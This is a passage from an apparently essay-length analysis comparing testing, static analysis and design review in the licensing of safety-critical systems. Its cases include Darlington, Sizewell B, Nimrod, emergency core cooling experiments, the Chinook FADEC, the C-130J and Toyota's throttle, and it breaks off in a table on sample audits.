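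Testing could still find the error. A tester who tries boundary values would set power to 50 and pressure to 90 and see the failure immediately. Random testing would take longer. With powers from 0 to 100 and pressures from 0 to 119, there are 12,120 possible pairs of readings, and the program gets 20 of them wrong. If all pairs are equally likely, it takes about 1,800 tests to have a 95% chance of hitting one of the 20. The difficulty grows with the number of inputs. A later version of Darlington's first shutdown system had 84 inputs, according to Lawford and Wassyng. If each input had a single boundary and could fall on either side of it, there would be 2⁸⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10²⁵, far too many to test. Reviewers avoid this problem by comparing one small piece at a time, since each piece usually depends on only a few inputs.

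Writing the requirements as a table can expose a mistake before anyone looks at the code. If the engineer had labelled the rows "power below 50" and "power above 50", the table would break the second rule, and somebody would have to decide what should happen at 50. Taylor told Craigen and colleagues that the tables at Darlington were laborious to write for this reason, but easier to understand than the English they replaced.

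The real tables were much bigger than these. Kelly shows a routine that averages neutron detector readings. It has 433 lines, but only 34 are executable, and most of the rest are comments and declarations. Its tables would fill about 21 pages. The teams did nearly everything by hand, using a spreadsheet program to lay out the tables. Craigen and colleagues estimate the total effort at 35 person-years.

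Parnas wanted inspectors to have quiet time to think, regular breaks, and open discussion of their results. But Kelly remembers working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year and passing spreadsheets across a network, with few discussions. Tired people checking thousands of table entries make mistakes, and the teams did find errors in the function tables as well as in the specification. The independent comparison would catch many of these, because an error in one table usually shows up as a mismatch, but it would miss a mistake that happened to make faulty code look right.

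### What the Darlington review found

The people involved disagree about how much the review achieved. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that it had uncovered a major error, caused by ambiguous documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Taylor said that nobody had found a safety-critical problem with the software, though there were other discrepancies. Dominic Chan, who led the work on the requirements for the first system, remembered no major discrepancies and thought the proofs had added little except to convince the regulator. Parnas and Taylor may both be right, if the error was a serious departure from the specification that would not have prevented a shutdown. The regulator kept a list of discrepancies for Ontario Hydro's safety division to resolve, and the programmers changed the code only where there was a safety concern.

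Rick Hohendorf, who led the team that derived the tables from the code, found some of the rules arbitrary and frustrating. He still valued the exercise because it exposed unnecessary complexity and some timing problems, and because, in his experience, nobody outside a development group would otherwise look hard at its code. Ontario Hydro had also hired Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and a separate analysis based on her approach worked backwards from dangerous outcomes to the program faults that could cause them. It found no error that could lead to a hazard, but it prompted 42 changes to the code, possibly more than the work on the tables had.

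The regulator allowed operation at 1% power in November 1989, after the inspection of the first shutdown system, and at full power in February 1990, after the second. In a letter of 23 February, it called the software acceptable for the present but unsuitable in the longer term, and asked Ontario Hydro to propose a programme for redesigning it. According to Wassyng and colleagues, the licence was conditional, ran for a set number of years and allowed no changes to the shutdown software during that time. The code was so poorly structured that even a small change might have forced the regulator to ask for the whole verification again.

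So a design review can succeed as a check on safety and still leave the regulator with a program that nobody may change. Kelly describes the utility's frustration at having to rewrite the software after spending more than $18 million on proving it correct. He argues that the effort did not increase safety, and that the reviewers concentrated on whether the code met its requirements while neglecting the compiler, the timing, the arithmetic and the small kernel that ran the rest of the software. By contrast, in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, written with the computer scientist Jan Madey, Asmis and Parnas maintained that systematically comparing a program with its engineering specification is what makes software usable in many safety-critical roles.

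Much of the difficulty came from reviewing a finished program that nobody had written with review in mind. Lawford and Wassyng think any other formal method would have fared just as badly. Parnas said at the time that the rewrite he had recommended would have made the verification cheaper. Ontario Hydro and AECL also complained that the rules had changed during the project. The regulator had first used a Canadian quality standard, then an international one, and then Parnas's tables, so the developers could not know in advance what it would accept.

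For the redesign in the 1990s, the two companies agreed on the procedure with the regulator beforehand. Programmers wrote each subprogram to fetch all its inputs, then do its calculations, then set its outputs, which makes a function table much easier to derive. They isolated each likely change in its own module. The analysts verified the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, instead of verifying the code directly against the requirements. An automated theorem prover handled about 70% of the more than 200 blocks of the design, and could rerun its proofs overnight whenever a document changed. Analysts repeated the prover's work by hand, because an undetected fault in the tool could have hidden a fault in the design. With these steps in place, the regulator checked only samples of the result.

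### Sizewell B and its hundred thousand lines

Britain's nuclear inspectorate faced a larger program at Sizewell B, whose computer-based protection system came from the American firm Westinghouse. A minister told Parliament in 1990 that the inspectorate would not allow fuel into the reactor until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard, 1990). According to Hansard, another minister later said that for the software, the inspectorate wanted proof of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and thorough testing from the prototype to the final product.

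N. J. Ward, whose firm TA Consultancy Services carried out the largest part of the assessment, describes it in a paper for *SAFECOMP '93* (Gorski, 1993). The operator, Nuclear Electric, arranged five checks, each covering a different step between the requirements and the working machine.

| Check | Who did it | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory analysis | NNC, an engineering company | Each specification with the one above it, and the code with the lowest one |
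| Design assessment | Nuclear Electric's own team | The specifications with essential functions and with lessons from earlier British reactors |
| Static analysis | TA Consultancy Services | The source code with its specifications |
| Comparison of source and installed code | Nuclear Electric's own team | The source code with the machine code in the memory chips |
| Dynamic testing | Rolls-Royce and Associates | The behaviour of one of the four channels with the behaviour expected in about 55,000 random tests |

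All five were independent of Westinghouse, but Nuclear Electric, which needed the licence, did two of them itself and commissioned the rest.

The comparison of source and installed code addressed one of Kelly's complaints about Darlington. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that runs. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one, and reviewing the source code would not reveal the error. Nuclear Electric's team therefore took the machine code from the chips and set out to prove that it did the same thing as the source code.

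### How MALPAS checks a program

TA Consultancy Services did the static analysis with MALPAS, a tool developed from research for the Ministry of Defence. The analysts began with the procedures that called no others and worked upwards, covering all the code that could run while the system was operating. Before analysing each procedure, they translated it into the tool's own language, mostly automatically. They sometimes had to translate pointers, which refer to a place in memory instead of naming a variable, by hand.

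The tool then examines a procedure at three levels. Flow analysis looks for structural faults, such as code that the program can enter but never leave, and checks which outputs depend on which inputs. Semantic analysis works out the relation between inputs and outputs along every path, much as the Darlington teams did by hand. For the five-line trip routine, it would report, among other things, that the program does not trip when power is 50 or more and pressure is below 100. An analyst would still have to notice that this conflicts with the requirement.

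Compliance analysis makes that comparison mathematically. The analyst writes down what must be true before the procedure runs and what must be true afterwards. For the trip routine, the second condition would be

trip = 1 if and only if (power ≤ 50 and pressure ≥ 80) or pressure ≥ 100

MALPAS then calculates the set of inputs for which the code breaks the condition, which it calls the threat. Here the threat would be

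power = 50 and 80 ≤ pressure < 100

If the code and the condition agree everywhere, the tool reports that the threat is false. This result is stronger than any number of passed tests because it covers every input to the procedure.

That result depends on a lot of human judgement. Westinghouse had written its specifications in English, at varying levels of detail, so the analysts had to decide what they meant before putting them into mathematics. For every loop in the program, they had to supply a statement that stays true on each pass. The tool often produced a threat too complicated to simplify, and the analyst would rewrite the condition and try again. To keep the work consistent, the firm wrote about 200 pages of procedures and had colleagues review every analysis. The team grew from 15 people at the start of 1992 to more than 80 by May 1993.

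### What the analysts found at Sizewell B

By April 1993 the team had finished with 55% of the software and had raised just under 2,000 comments, or about one for every 30 lines. Representatives of TA Consultancy Services, Nuclear Electric and Westinghouse then met, often with the inspectorate present, to agree on what to do about each comment.

| Outcome | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
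| No action | 52% | 1,000 |
| Change to the specification or requirements | 40% | 800 |
| Change to the code, not critical | 8% | 160 |
| Essential change to the code, to prevent a possible malfunction | 0% | 0 |

Five times as many comments led to a change in the documents as to a change in the code. Correcting the documents was still worthwhile, because later engineers will rely on the specification when they modify the system. The zero may mean that Westinghouse had already removed the dangerous faults through its own checks. But two of the three companies deciding what counted as essential had an interest in a low number, and 45% of the software was still to come. Ward, whose firm sold the tool, calls the tool and methods very suitable. He says the analysis verified the code against its low-level and intermediate specifications and greatly increased confidence in it, but was not a formal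 proof that the software was safe.

The analysts also left out some matters of timing and of interaction with the hardware, such as a communication procedure that has to wait for a specified time, and told Nuclear Electric to check these in other ways. Ward considered testing the better method there, partly because it would also show whether the specified wait was the right one. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe the plan to run the tests on a representative set of the equipment.

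Outside experts still worried about the software's reliability. While the reactor was under construction, The Independent reported that the British Computer Society had written an open letter to the inspectorate. The society thought the software too long and complex to be completely reliable, considered it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program, and suggested upgrading the hard-wired backup. According to another report in The Independent, advisers to the Health and Safety Executive, the inspectorate's parent body, also worried that such complex software would contain undetected design faults. The analysts could answer part of this objection by pointing out that they examined every procedure in detail. But they could not promise that individually correct procedures would work correctly together, and a better backup would help whether or not the analysis had missed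 something.

In 2020, EDF's Hinkley Point C project chose the engineering firm Atkins to check the protection software with the MALPAS tool before fuel loading. Atkins called this the biggest formal proof yet with MALPAS (Nuclear Engineering International, *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software*, 2020). No results appear to be public yet.

### Errors that a perfect comparison leaves in place

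A comparison misses any error that the code and the requirements share. If the engineer had also put "power below 50" in the requirements table for the trip routine, the two tables would match and MALPAS would report that the threat was false. Littlewood and colleagues warn that mistakes in specifying requirements generally have the most serious impact.

Reviewers can reduce this risk by asking people who understand the reactor to read the requirements, which is easier when they are written as tables. In the Darlington redesign, nuclear engineers who were not programmers could read the tables and judge whether the behaviour was right. But that judgement depends on knowledge of reactors, and the mathematics does not support it.

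The requirements may also be right while the reviewers' description of the equipment is wrong. Lawford and Wassyng set out what a full verification has to prove:

REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

REQ is the required relation between physical conditions in the plant and the system's actions. IN describes how the sensors turn those conditions into numbers, SOF describes what the software does with the numbers, and OUT describes how the equipment turns the software's outputs into action. The symbol ∘ means that the function on its right is applied first, and its output goes to the function on its left. In the example, coolant at 500.3 kelvin produces 3.4 volts at a sensor, a converter turns this into the number 2,785, and the software turns that back into 500 kelvin.

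If IN is wrong, the equation can hold on paper but fail in the plant. For example, a sensor may have an undocumented maximum reading just below the trip limit. The temperature could then rise far past the limit while the software kept receiving a reading below it and handling that reading as specified. The original Darlington review stated the requirements in terms of the software's inputs and outputs, which left the sensors out of the comparison. Parnas said he would have preferred to state them in terms of physical quantities.

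Assumptions about use can fail in the same way. A review that assumes regular restarts provides little evidence about a system left running. The parties at Darlington debated whether to restart the shutdown software periodically, which would limit the sequences of events that the statistical tests had to cover. Parnas cited as a warning the Patriot missile system, which needed regular restarts and did not get them, leading to a fatal failure during the Gulf War.

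Lawford and Wassyng tell developers not to present formal verification as a way to reduce testing. Analysts verify a model of the system, whereas testers run the real one, with its sensors, compiler and clock. The testing at Darlington had its own weakness, though, because the staff who processed the results by hand were several months behind. When Parnas visited the station, the software had been running under test for months. He asked to see the results of one test and found a discrepancy.

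### The Nimrod safety case

Comparing a design with its requirements cannot reveal a hazard that nobody thought of when writing them. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, concluded that escaping fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. Design changes made years apart had combined to create the danger. The duct was a potential source of ignition close to fuel, and air-to-air refuelling, added later, created a new way for fuel to escape.

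BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, drew up the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence's project team between 2001 and 2005. It was supposed to identify this kind of danger. According to Haddon-Cave, the company left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without reading the company's reports. Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

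Defenders of design review can fairly say that this was a bad review and tells us little about what a good one can do. Haddon-Cave largely agrees. He concluded that if the people preparing the safety case had used proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The duct was in plain view, and recognising that fuel should not reach it required no calculation.

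The reply is convincing about the Nimrod, but a reviewer still can't establish that a list of hazards is complete. At Darlington and Sizewell B, a reviewer could establish that every routine had been compared with its specification because there was a complete list of routines, but no such list exists for the ways an aircraft or a reactor can go wrong. A regulator can ask who drew up the list of hazards, whether they inspected the actual aircraft, how they looked for combinations of old and new equipment, and why any hazard is still open. Good answers make an omission less likely but don't rule it out.

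Asmis admits that regulators, too, work from imagined accidents, such as the classic broken pipe. He says that real accidents almost never happen as imagined, but that the defences built for the imagined ones usually work well anyway.

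## Which design flaws each method found or missed

Asmis's broken pipe was at the center of a long public dispute in the United States, and experiments settled much of it. If a large pipe bursts in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water flashes into steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, so an emergency system has to inject more water before the metal cladding around the fuel overheats. Because nobody would break a pipe in a working power station to test this, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied mainly on calculations as evidence that the emergency system would work.

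### Emergency core cooling, 1970 to 1988

Over the winter of 1970–71, researchers in Idaho simulated a loss-of-coolant accident on a rig called Semiscale, which had an electrically heated core nine inches across. They let the water escape through a simulated break and then injected the emergency coolant. To their surprise, steam pressure in the vessel blocked the incoming water, and about 90% of it left through the break without reaching the core. According to Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site, engineers had to lower the safety margins they had assumed for commercial reactors, and the findings led the AEC to hold hearings.

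In February 1971 the AEC adopted a rule that called for "abundant emergency core cooling" but set no temperature limit. Four months later it issued interim criteria that took effect at once. A court opinion printed in Environmental Law Reporter (1975) quotes the AEC's reasons, which were the Semiscale tests and changes in the industry's designs.

The hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), Daniel Ford testified that he was astonished by how many people at the AEC's own laboratories disagreed with its official position. As a critic of the AEC, Ford had reason to stress this disagreement, but Semiscale researchers also travelled to Washington for the hearings, so the AEC could hear from them directly.

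The AEC's final rule, announced in December 1973, limited the cladding temperature to 1,204°C (2,200°F). In calculating that temperature, operators had to assume that the fuel gave off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard figure, and that all the water injected during the first phase of a break in an inlet pipe bypassed the core. In effect, every licence calculation had to assume a result slightly worse than Semiscale's.

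A test with a real reactor took much longer. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, or LOFT, was a small nuclear reactor built for accident tests, with about one-sixtieth the volume of a power station's reactor. Its completion date slipped from 1971 to 1973 and beyond, partly because manufacturers could not deliver the main pump and heat exchangers on schedule. LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978. Water cooled the fuel sooner than the conservative calculations had predicted, and in the large-break tests of the next few years the cladding stayed below the temperature limit. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, kept that limit but let operators replace the prescribed assumptions with realistic calculations, provided they allowed for the uncertainty.

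Tests corrected the calculations twice, in opposite directions. Semiscale revealed a physical effect that the calculations had underestimated, and comparing the computer code with its specification would not have revealed it. But Semiscale also exaggerated the effect, because hot walls turn water to steam and a core one-fifteenth as wide as a power reactor's has about fifteen times as much wall area per litre of water. LOFT was more like a power reactor, though engineers later questioned whether the temperature sensors fixed to the outside of its fuel rods had helped to cool the rods.

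A regulator who relies on a scale model therefore needs an analysis of how the result changes with size. While the effect of size was uncertain, it was sensible for the AEC to make pessimistic assumptions, although operators had to work under them for about 15 years.

### The Chinook's engine software

The people who read the engine-control code for the RAF's Chinook Mk 2 helicopter were more worried than those who relied on tests and flying hours. The FADEC (full authority digital engine control) was a computer system that controlled how much fuel the engines received, using a primary program and a backup.

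A test in 1989 had already exposed one design flaw, according to Computer Weekly's *The Chinook accident in 1989*. Testers disconnected a speed sensor to simulate damage from small arms fire while the other sensor was registering a fault. With no signal from either, the FADEC should have held the fuel supply steady. Instead, it treated the missing signals as a sign that the engines had slowed, and added fuel. The rotors reached up to 140% of their normal speed, causing millions of pounds' worth of damage.

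An aircraft in service would rarely lose both signals at once, so a random sample of ordinary flights would hardly ever include this condition. The testers reached it because they deliberately introduced a fault, and perhaps also because another fault was already present.

Boscombe Down, the ministry's aircraft test establishment, also wanted the code examined. An internal document quoted in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) describes static analysis as Boscombe Down's normal procedure for safety-critical software. It adds that the mathematics reveals only what a reader could in principle see in the code and its documents. The computer services company EDS began the analysis but stopped early because it was finding so many discrepancies.

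Computer Weekly's *EDS report on 'dangerous' Chinook software published for the first time* gives the totals. Category 1 is the most serious, category 3 covers documentation errors such as typos, and category 4 covers style.

| Where the anomaly lay | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary program | 13 | 111 | 42 | 81 | 247 |
| Backup program | 8 | 43 | 15 | 20 | 86 |
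| Tracing between documents | 35 | 39 | 75 | 3 | 152 |
| Total | 56 | 193 | 132 | 104 | 485 |

EDS had covered 17.8% of about 16,000 lines and raised roughly one anomaly for every six lines covered. Almost half of the anomalies were in categories 3 and 4, which do not affect how the software runs. In the two programs themselves, EDS put 21 anomalies in category 1, or about one for every 135 lines covered.

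Extrapolating these figures to the whole program would be a mistake, because the 102 modules that EDS examined were shorter than the rest. They made up 45% of the modules but less than 18% of the lines, so the unread modules were on average nearly four times as long. Longer modules tend to be harder to get right, but what EDS would have found in them is unknown.

Hawker Siddeley, which supplied the backup system, answered EDS's questions about category 1 and 2 anomalies. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty* reports that EDS called the answers adequate, or more thorough where safety was in question. But EDS was dissatisfied with some of them because they always implied that the code and documents needed no changes. Boscombe Down's specialists recommended rewriting the software, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook ZD576*, but the ministry put the helicopter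 into service without a rewrite.

On 2 June 1994 a Chinook Mk 2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. Boscombe Down had suspended its trial flights the day before, according to *RAF JUSTICE*, a dossier on the crash. The cause is still disputed. Senior RAF officers blamed the pilots. The government set that finding aside after an independent review in 2011, but the review did not establish what had happened.

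Investigators found a fault code in the memory of one engine computer, the same code that an engine computer had displayed in the 1989 accident. The ministry told Parliament that the code indicated a "soft fault", which could not affect safe operation and could result from a routine switch of power supply (Hansard (2001)). In October 2025 the ministry was still answering questions about the engine control system, including one about two incidents in April 1994 that had each led to an engine replacement (Parallel Parliament, *Chinook Helicopters* (2025)).

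The Register's *Please shut up about the Mull of Kintyre Chinook crash* (2010) calls the RAF's Chinook fleet a rare procurement success for the ministry. A good record is evidence about the software in use while the fleet earned it, but it is weaker evidence about the version in use in June 1994, because the ministry introduced nine software changes later that year. One gave the FADEC a memory for the position of the engine condition lever, to prevent an engine from shutting down (Hansard, 2001).

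Boscombe Down had to decide whether the documents and code supported a confident safety claim, and the review showed that they did not. It did not show that the software had caused an accident or would cause one. The ministry could reasonably have disputed how serious each anomaly was, but to do that properly it needed someone to finish the analysis.

### The C-130J comparison

A fair comparison of the methods would require counting the flaws reviewers find in finished programs that have already passed a known standard of testing. The closest attempt is the British static analysis of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, but people close to the work disagree about whether the programs were finished.

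The Ministry of Defence commissioned an independent assessment because it was about to take delivery of an aircraft with many safety-critical software systems (Granville and Harrison, 1998). Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems each analysed about half of the software, covering only programs in the two most critical classes under DO-178B, the civil aviation standard. Level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and Level B is for the next most serious failures.

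QinetiQ, a defence research company, later published the number of anomalies per thousand lines of code. SPARK is a restricted version of the language Ada, designed to make programs easier to analyse. PLM and Lucol are specialised languages for controllers.

| Language | Worst program | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PLM | not given | 20 | not given |
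| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| Lucol | not given | 12.5 | not given |
| SPARK | not given | 4 | not given |

The best C and Ada programs were generated automatically. About 1% of anomalies had safety implications. If that share held in every language, 100,000 lines of average Ada would contain 2,500 anomalies, 25 of which would matter for safety. QinetiQ found no discernible difference between Level A and Level B, and concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves anomalies that static analysis finds.

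Dewi Daniels, who led one of the Lloyd's Register teams, objects in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019) that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B's verification process when the analysts read it, so the results don't measure how well that process works. Deadlines had forced the firms to analyse the code before the developers tested it. The analysts also recorded everything they noticed, from faults that could contribute to a catastrophe to spelling mistakes.

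Daniels personally analysed the worst program, which had an anomaly for every two lines. The supplier had never written safety-critical software and had given the job to a single contractor. The design did not match the requirements, and the code did not match the design. The ordinary certification process caught what the static analysis caught in this case. Daniels says the engineer who judged compliance for the civil authority also rejected the program, and Lockheed bought a replacement from another supplier.

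Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK* says that Aerosystems instead worked after the aircraft was certified, and found significant, safety-critical errors in Level A code. Praxis sold SPARK and its tools, so it had a commercial interest in that result. Its brochure also says that SPARK code had a tenth of the errors of Ada, and Ada a tenth of the errors of C. In QinetiQ's averages, Ada had about six times the errors of SPARK, and C had between one and seven times the errors of Ada.

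Daniels seems the more reliable source on the general timing. He was writing from memory more than 20 years later, but he had done the work and gives details that anyone else involved could contradict if they were wrong. He allows that some of the software may have completed verification, so both accounts could be partly true if Aerosystems found its serious errors in that software.

Even if every program had been finished, the comparison between levels would be weaker than it looks. DO-178B sets 66 objectives for Level A and 65 for Level B, according to Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. The main additional demand at Level A is a stricter measure of test coverage, under which each condition in a decision must be shown to change the outcome on its own. For the earlier example, in which a reactor at half power or less must trip at 80 bar, three tests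 would do:

| Power | Pressure | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | Trip |
| 60 | 90 | No trip |
| 40 | 70 | No trip |

These still miss the error at exactly 50% power, so it isn't surprising if the extra coverage removes few of the faults that reviewers find. Comparing Levels A and B measures roughly what the stricter coverage adds, not the value of testing in general.

The ranking of languages is better supported, and Daniels accepts that SPARK had fewer defects than Ada, and Ada fewer than C. But there was only one SPARK program, and its developers had also specified it in tables of the kind Parnas used at Darlington and verified it mathematically. Its low defect rate may owe as much to those methods as to the language. Praxis reports one direct comparison from the same project. Engineers had failed to trace a coding error in a week of testing, then found it within minutes of converting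 the code to SPARK. They presumably knew from testing that something was wrong and used the analysis to locate it.

A Federal Aviation Administration study of cheaper alternatives to DO-178B credits the software standard with helping to produce systems with "excellent operational histories". Rushby is more cautious and thinks, based on recorded incidents, that recent flight software may fail about once every 10 million hours or more often. That is at least a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures, though the two rates are not directly comparable because most failures are not catastrophic.

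### A fault that appears once in 20 years

In a May 2026 talk, *Experience with static analysis*, Robert Stroud of Adelard, a British firm that assesses safety-critical systems, discusses what static analysis tools find in software that already has a high-level safety certificate. His main example is a widely used system for controlling industrial processes, although his slides do not state that system's own certification.

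One fault was in a timer. The system's clock counted milliseconds in a 32-bit number, but the processor could copy only 16 bits at a time, so it read the clock in two steps. If the clock changed between the steps, the two halves could combine into a wrong time, just as someone who reads the minutes at 9:59 and the hour at 10:00 gets 10:59. This mistake made the software record a start time 65.5 seconds in the future.

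The error requires the clock to roll over between the two steps. The gap lasts 100 nanoseconds and the lower half of the clock rolls over every 65.536 seconds, so the chance of hitting it on any one reading is

100 × 10⁻⁹ / 65.536 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁹

At one reading per second, this fault occurs about once every 20.8 years in one device, so a tester would have to run the device for about 62 years to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Stroud points out that with 60 devices in service, the fault would appear about every four months. A tester could find it quickly by setting the clock just below the rollover and pausing the program between the two steps, but only someone who already suspected the fault would do that.

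Static analysis found the flaw without relying on luck, but people then had to sort through many irrelevant results. The tool, Polyspace Bug Finder, produced 2,462 findings in about 166,000 lines of code.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Findings from the tool | 2,462 |
| Significant findings after a first sort | 95 |
| Separate issues after merging related findings | 13 |
| Issues with a final recommendation | 8 |

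Six of the eight were race conditions, in which the result depends on the exact order of events, as with the timer. Several affected diagnostic messages or timestamps, which may matter little for safety. Stroud says the sorting takes skill, and that analysts reading another company's code need the supplier's help to understand its purpose.

Eight issues in about 120,000 lines is a rate of 0.07 per thousand lines, far below the one per thousand that some safety engineers call world class. But the count includes only faults of the kinds the tool looked for and the analysts considered significant. It would leave out, for example, an error that made a program consistently calculate the wrong trip pressure.

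The sorting also helps in interpreting the Chinook figures. A count of anomalies depends on how strict the reviewers are and whether they include spelling mistakes. At Sizewell B, nearly 2,000 comments led to no essential change in the code. A regulator can ask the developer to sort every finding and explain each dismissal, and honest explanations are more useful than the total.

### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle

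Reviewers with different access can disagree about the same design. After many American drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated unexpectedly, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to examine the electronic throttle. Over about ten months, NASA's engineers ran static analysis tools on the source code, built mathematical models of parts of the software, and tested the hardware. In their 2011 report, they said they had found no electronic fault that could explain the reports of dangerous acceleration, but that this did not prove such a fault impossible.

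In 2013 Michael Barr, a software engineer, reached a different conclusion as an expert witness in an Oklahoma court. He testified for the injured driver of a 2005 Toyota Camry, whose passenger had died. His team had studied the code for about 18 months, and he said a corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the program's tasks. That task controlled the throttle and ran several of the safeguards against throttle faults, so one failure could disable both. When engineers deliberately stopped the task in a running car, the throttle could stay open.

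Barr attributed part of the disagreement to what each team had seen. His team had seen the source code of a second chip, which monitored the main processor, and NASA had not. He also testified that NASA had believed the main processor's memory could detect and correct corrupted bits, but that in the 2005 Camry it could not. If so, NASA may have reasonably considered memory corruption unlikely, given what it had been told, and still have been wrong about the car.

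The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Barr had shown a way the throttle could stick open, but nobody showed that this had happened in the crash, and a civil verdict doesn't establish it as an engineering finding. This kind of failure might leave no trace, so his explanation is hard to confirm or rule out. Other causes, such as drivers pressing the wrong pedal and floor mats trapping the accelerator, probably account for many of the other reports.

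The case gives some support to deeper access, because the extra material revealed a specific failure that engineers could then test in a car. It also shows the risk of basing conclusions on the developer's description of a component. NASA could have checked whether the memory corrected errors by looking up the chip or deliberately corrupting a bit, without any new mathematics.

### Which method suits which flaw

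Finding more coding errors does not help much if the code correctly implements a faulty requirement. Rushby concludes from incident reports and other engineers' accounts that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors. The record is incomplete, because companies do not publish their internal data and a flaw becomes public only when it causes an incident. It also covers only faults that survived certification, so it leaves out the possibly thousands of programming errors that tests and reviews removed.

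When Rushby wrote, no crash of a passenger flight had been attributed to software. That changed with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which fit his diagnosis because the flight control software largely did what its designers had specified.

Flaws can also arise from interactions between systems. Rushby mentions an aircraft on which false signals from the thrust reversers, which slow the plane after landing, caused panels on the front of the wings to retract during take-off. A reviewer of either system alone could easily have missed this. Such interactions are one reason the US authority certifies only complete aircraft and engines, though Rushby doubts that anyone can still examine all of them in a modern aircraft.

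The table below is a judgement based on these cases and the earlier ones. None of them was a controlled experiment, and in most, testing and design review were not done equally well.

| Type of flaw | Method likelier to find it | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Rare input | Design review, if the trigger is too rare for random tests to reach. A targeted test also works when somebody suspects the condition. | Fair. The arithmetic is sound, but random tests caught the strain alarm's fault and a targeted test caught the Chinook's in 1989. |
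| Timing | Static analysis for race conditions; tests on real equipment for delays and waits. | Thin. It rests mainly on one product in Stroud's talk and on Ward's judgement at Sizewell B. |
| Wrong physical model | Physical tests, at as near full size as possible. | Good for finding that the model is wrong, from Semiscale and LOFT. Weaker for measuring by how much, because of scale. |
| Wrong requirement | Review of the requirements by people who know the plant or aircraft, or trials in real use. Comparing the code with the requirements cannot find it. | Good that such flaws survive both methods, from Rushby. Thin on which check would have caught them. |
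| Missing hazard | Inspection of the actual system by people looking for new dangers. Neither method is reliable. | Thin. The Nimrod inquiry concluded that a careful review would have found the danger, but no such review took place. |
| Interaction of parts | Tests of the complete system, including tests with parts deliberately broken, guided by a review of how the parts depend on each other. | Thin. Toyota's throttle suggests that the combination helps, but the cause of the crash is unproven. |

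## Checking a sample and relying on other people's work

ONR explains in its assessment of the EPR that it is seldom possible or necessary to assess a whole safety case, so its inspectors examine a sample. Whatever method they use, they cannot find flaws in the parts of the design they leave out. They put most of their effort into the protection system. They had no design details for some other equipment, including the system that decides which command a pump or valve obeys when several systems send it conflicting commands. They considered that system very important to safety, so ONR recorded a finding that the future operator must resolve before the safety equipment is delivered to the site.

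Checking a sample still revealed a problem, because the inspectors looked closely at the connections between systems. Less critical computers could send signals to the protection system, so a fault in one of them might have interfered with a reactor shutdown. EDF and AREVA agreed to make the communication one-way and to justify each exception.

For everything outside the sample, a regulator relies on what it knows about the developer's methods and on checks that other people have made.

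### The slice audit at Darlington

Ontario Hydro and AECL redesigned Darlington's shutdown software in the 1990s. The Canadian regulator had demanded a complete review of the original software. For the redesign, it instead selected a slice of the finished work and examined it in a walkthrough, according to Wassyng and colleagues. A slice is one part of the design, followed from requirement to code and test.

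To check a high-pressure trip, for example, an auditor might start with the table that states when the reactor must shut down. The auditor would find the modules that implement this requirement, then read how the design was verified against the table, how the code was verified against the design, and the test reports. If the trip pressure had changed halfway through the project, the auditor would check that each later step had been repeated. A slice crosses every stage of development, so it can expose careless verification even where the code is correct.

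Wassyng and colleagues think checking a sample is enough only if the people and the process have already passed inspection. The Canadian regulator knew both well. The companies had kept it informed while they wrote their procedures, and Parnas acted as a consultant throughout. The procedures gave the reason for each step, which helps an auditor judge whether skipping the step matters, though many software engineers criticised this practice at the time.

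The developer must also not be able to predict which slice will be checked, so the regulator should name it only after development has finished. If a company knows which 20 of its 200 modules the auditor will read, it can give those 20 to its best engineers. The auditor will then find no faults, however bad the other 180 are.

This arrangement took a lot of the regulator's time. Canada had few nuclear licensees, so the two sides could learn each other's positions in detail. Wassyng and colleagues suggest that a regulator with many applicants could instead publish precise requirements, or audit only the product and let a third party certify the people and the process.

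### What a clean slice proves

Suppose a program has *N* modules, *k* of them faulty, and the auditor picks *n* at random. The chance that the auditor picks no faulty module is

P(miss) = C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 200 modules and a slice of 20, the auditor's chances are as follows.

| Faulty modules among 200 | Chance that a slice of 20 includes at least one |
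|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 40 | 99% |

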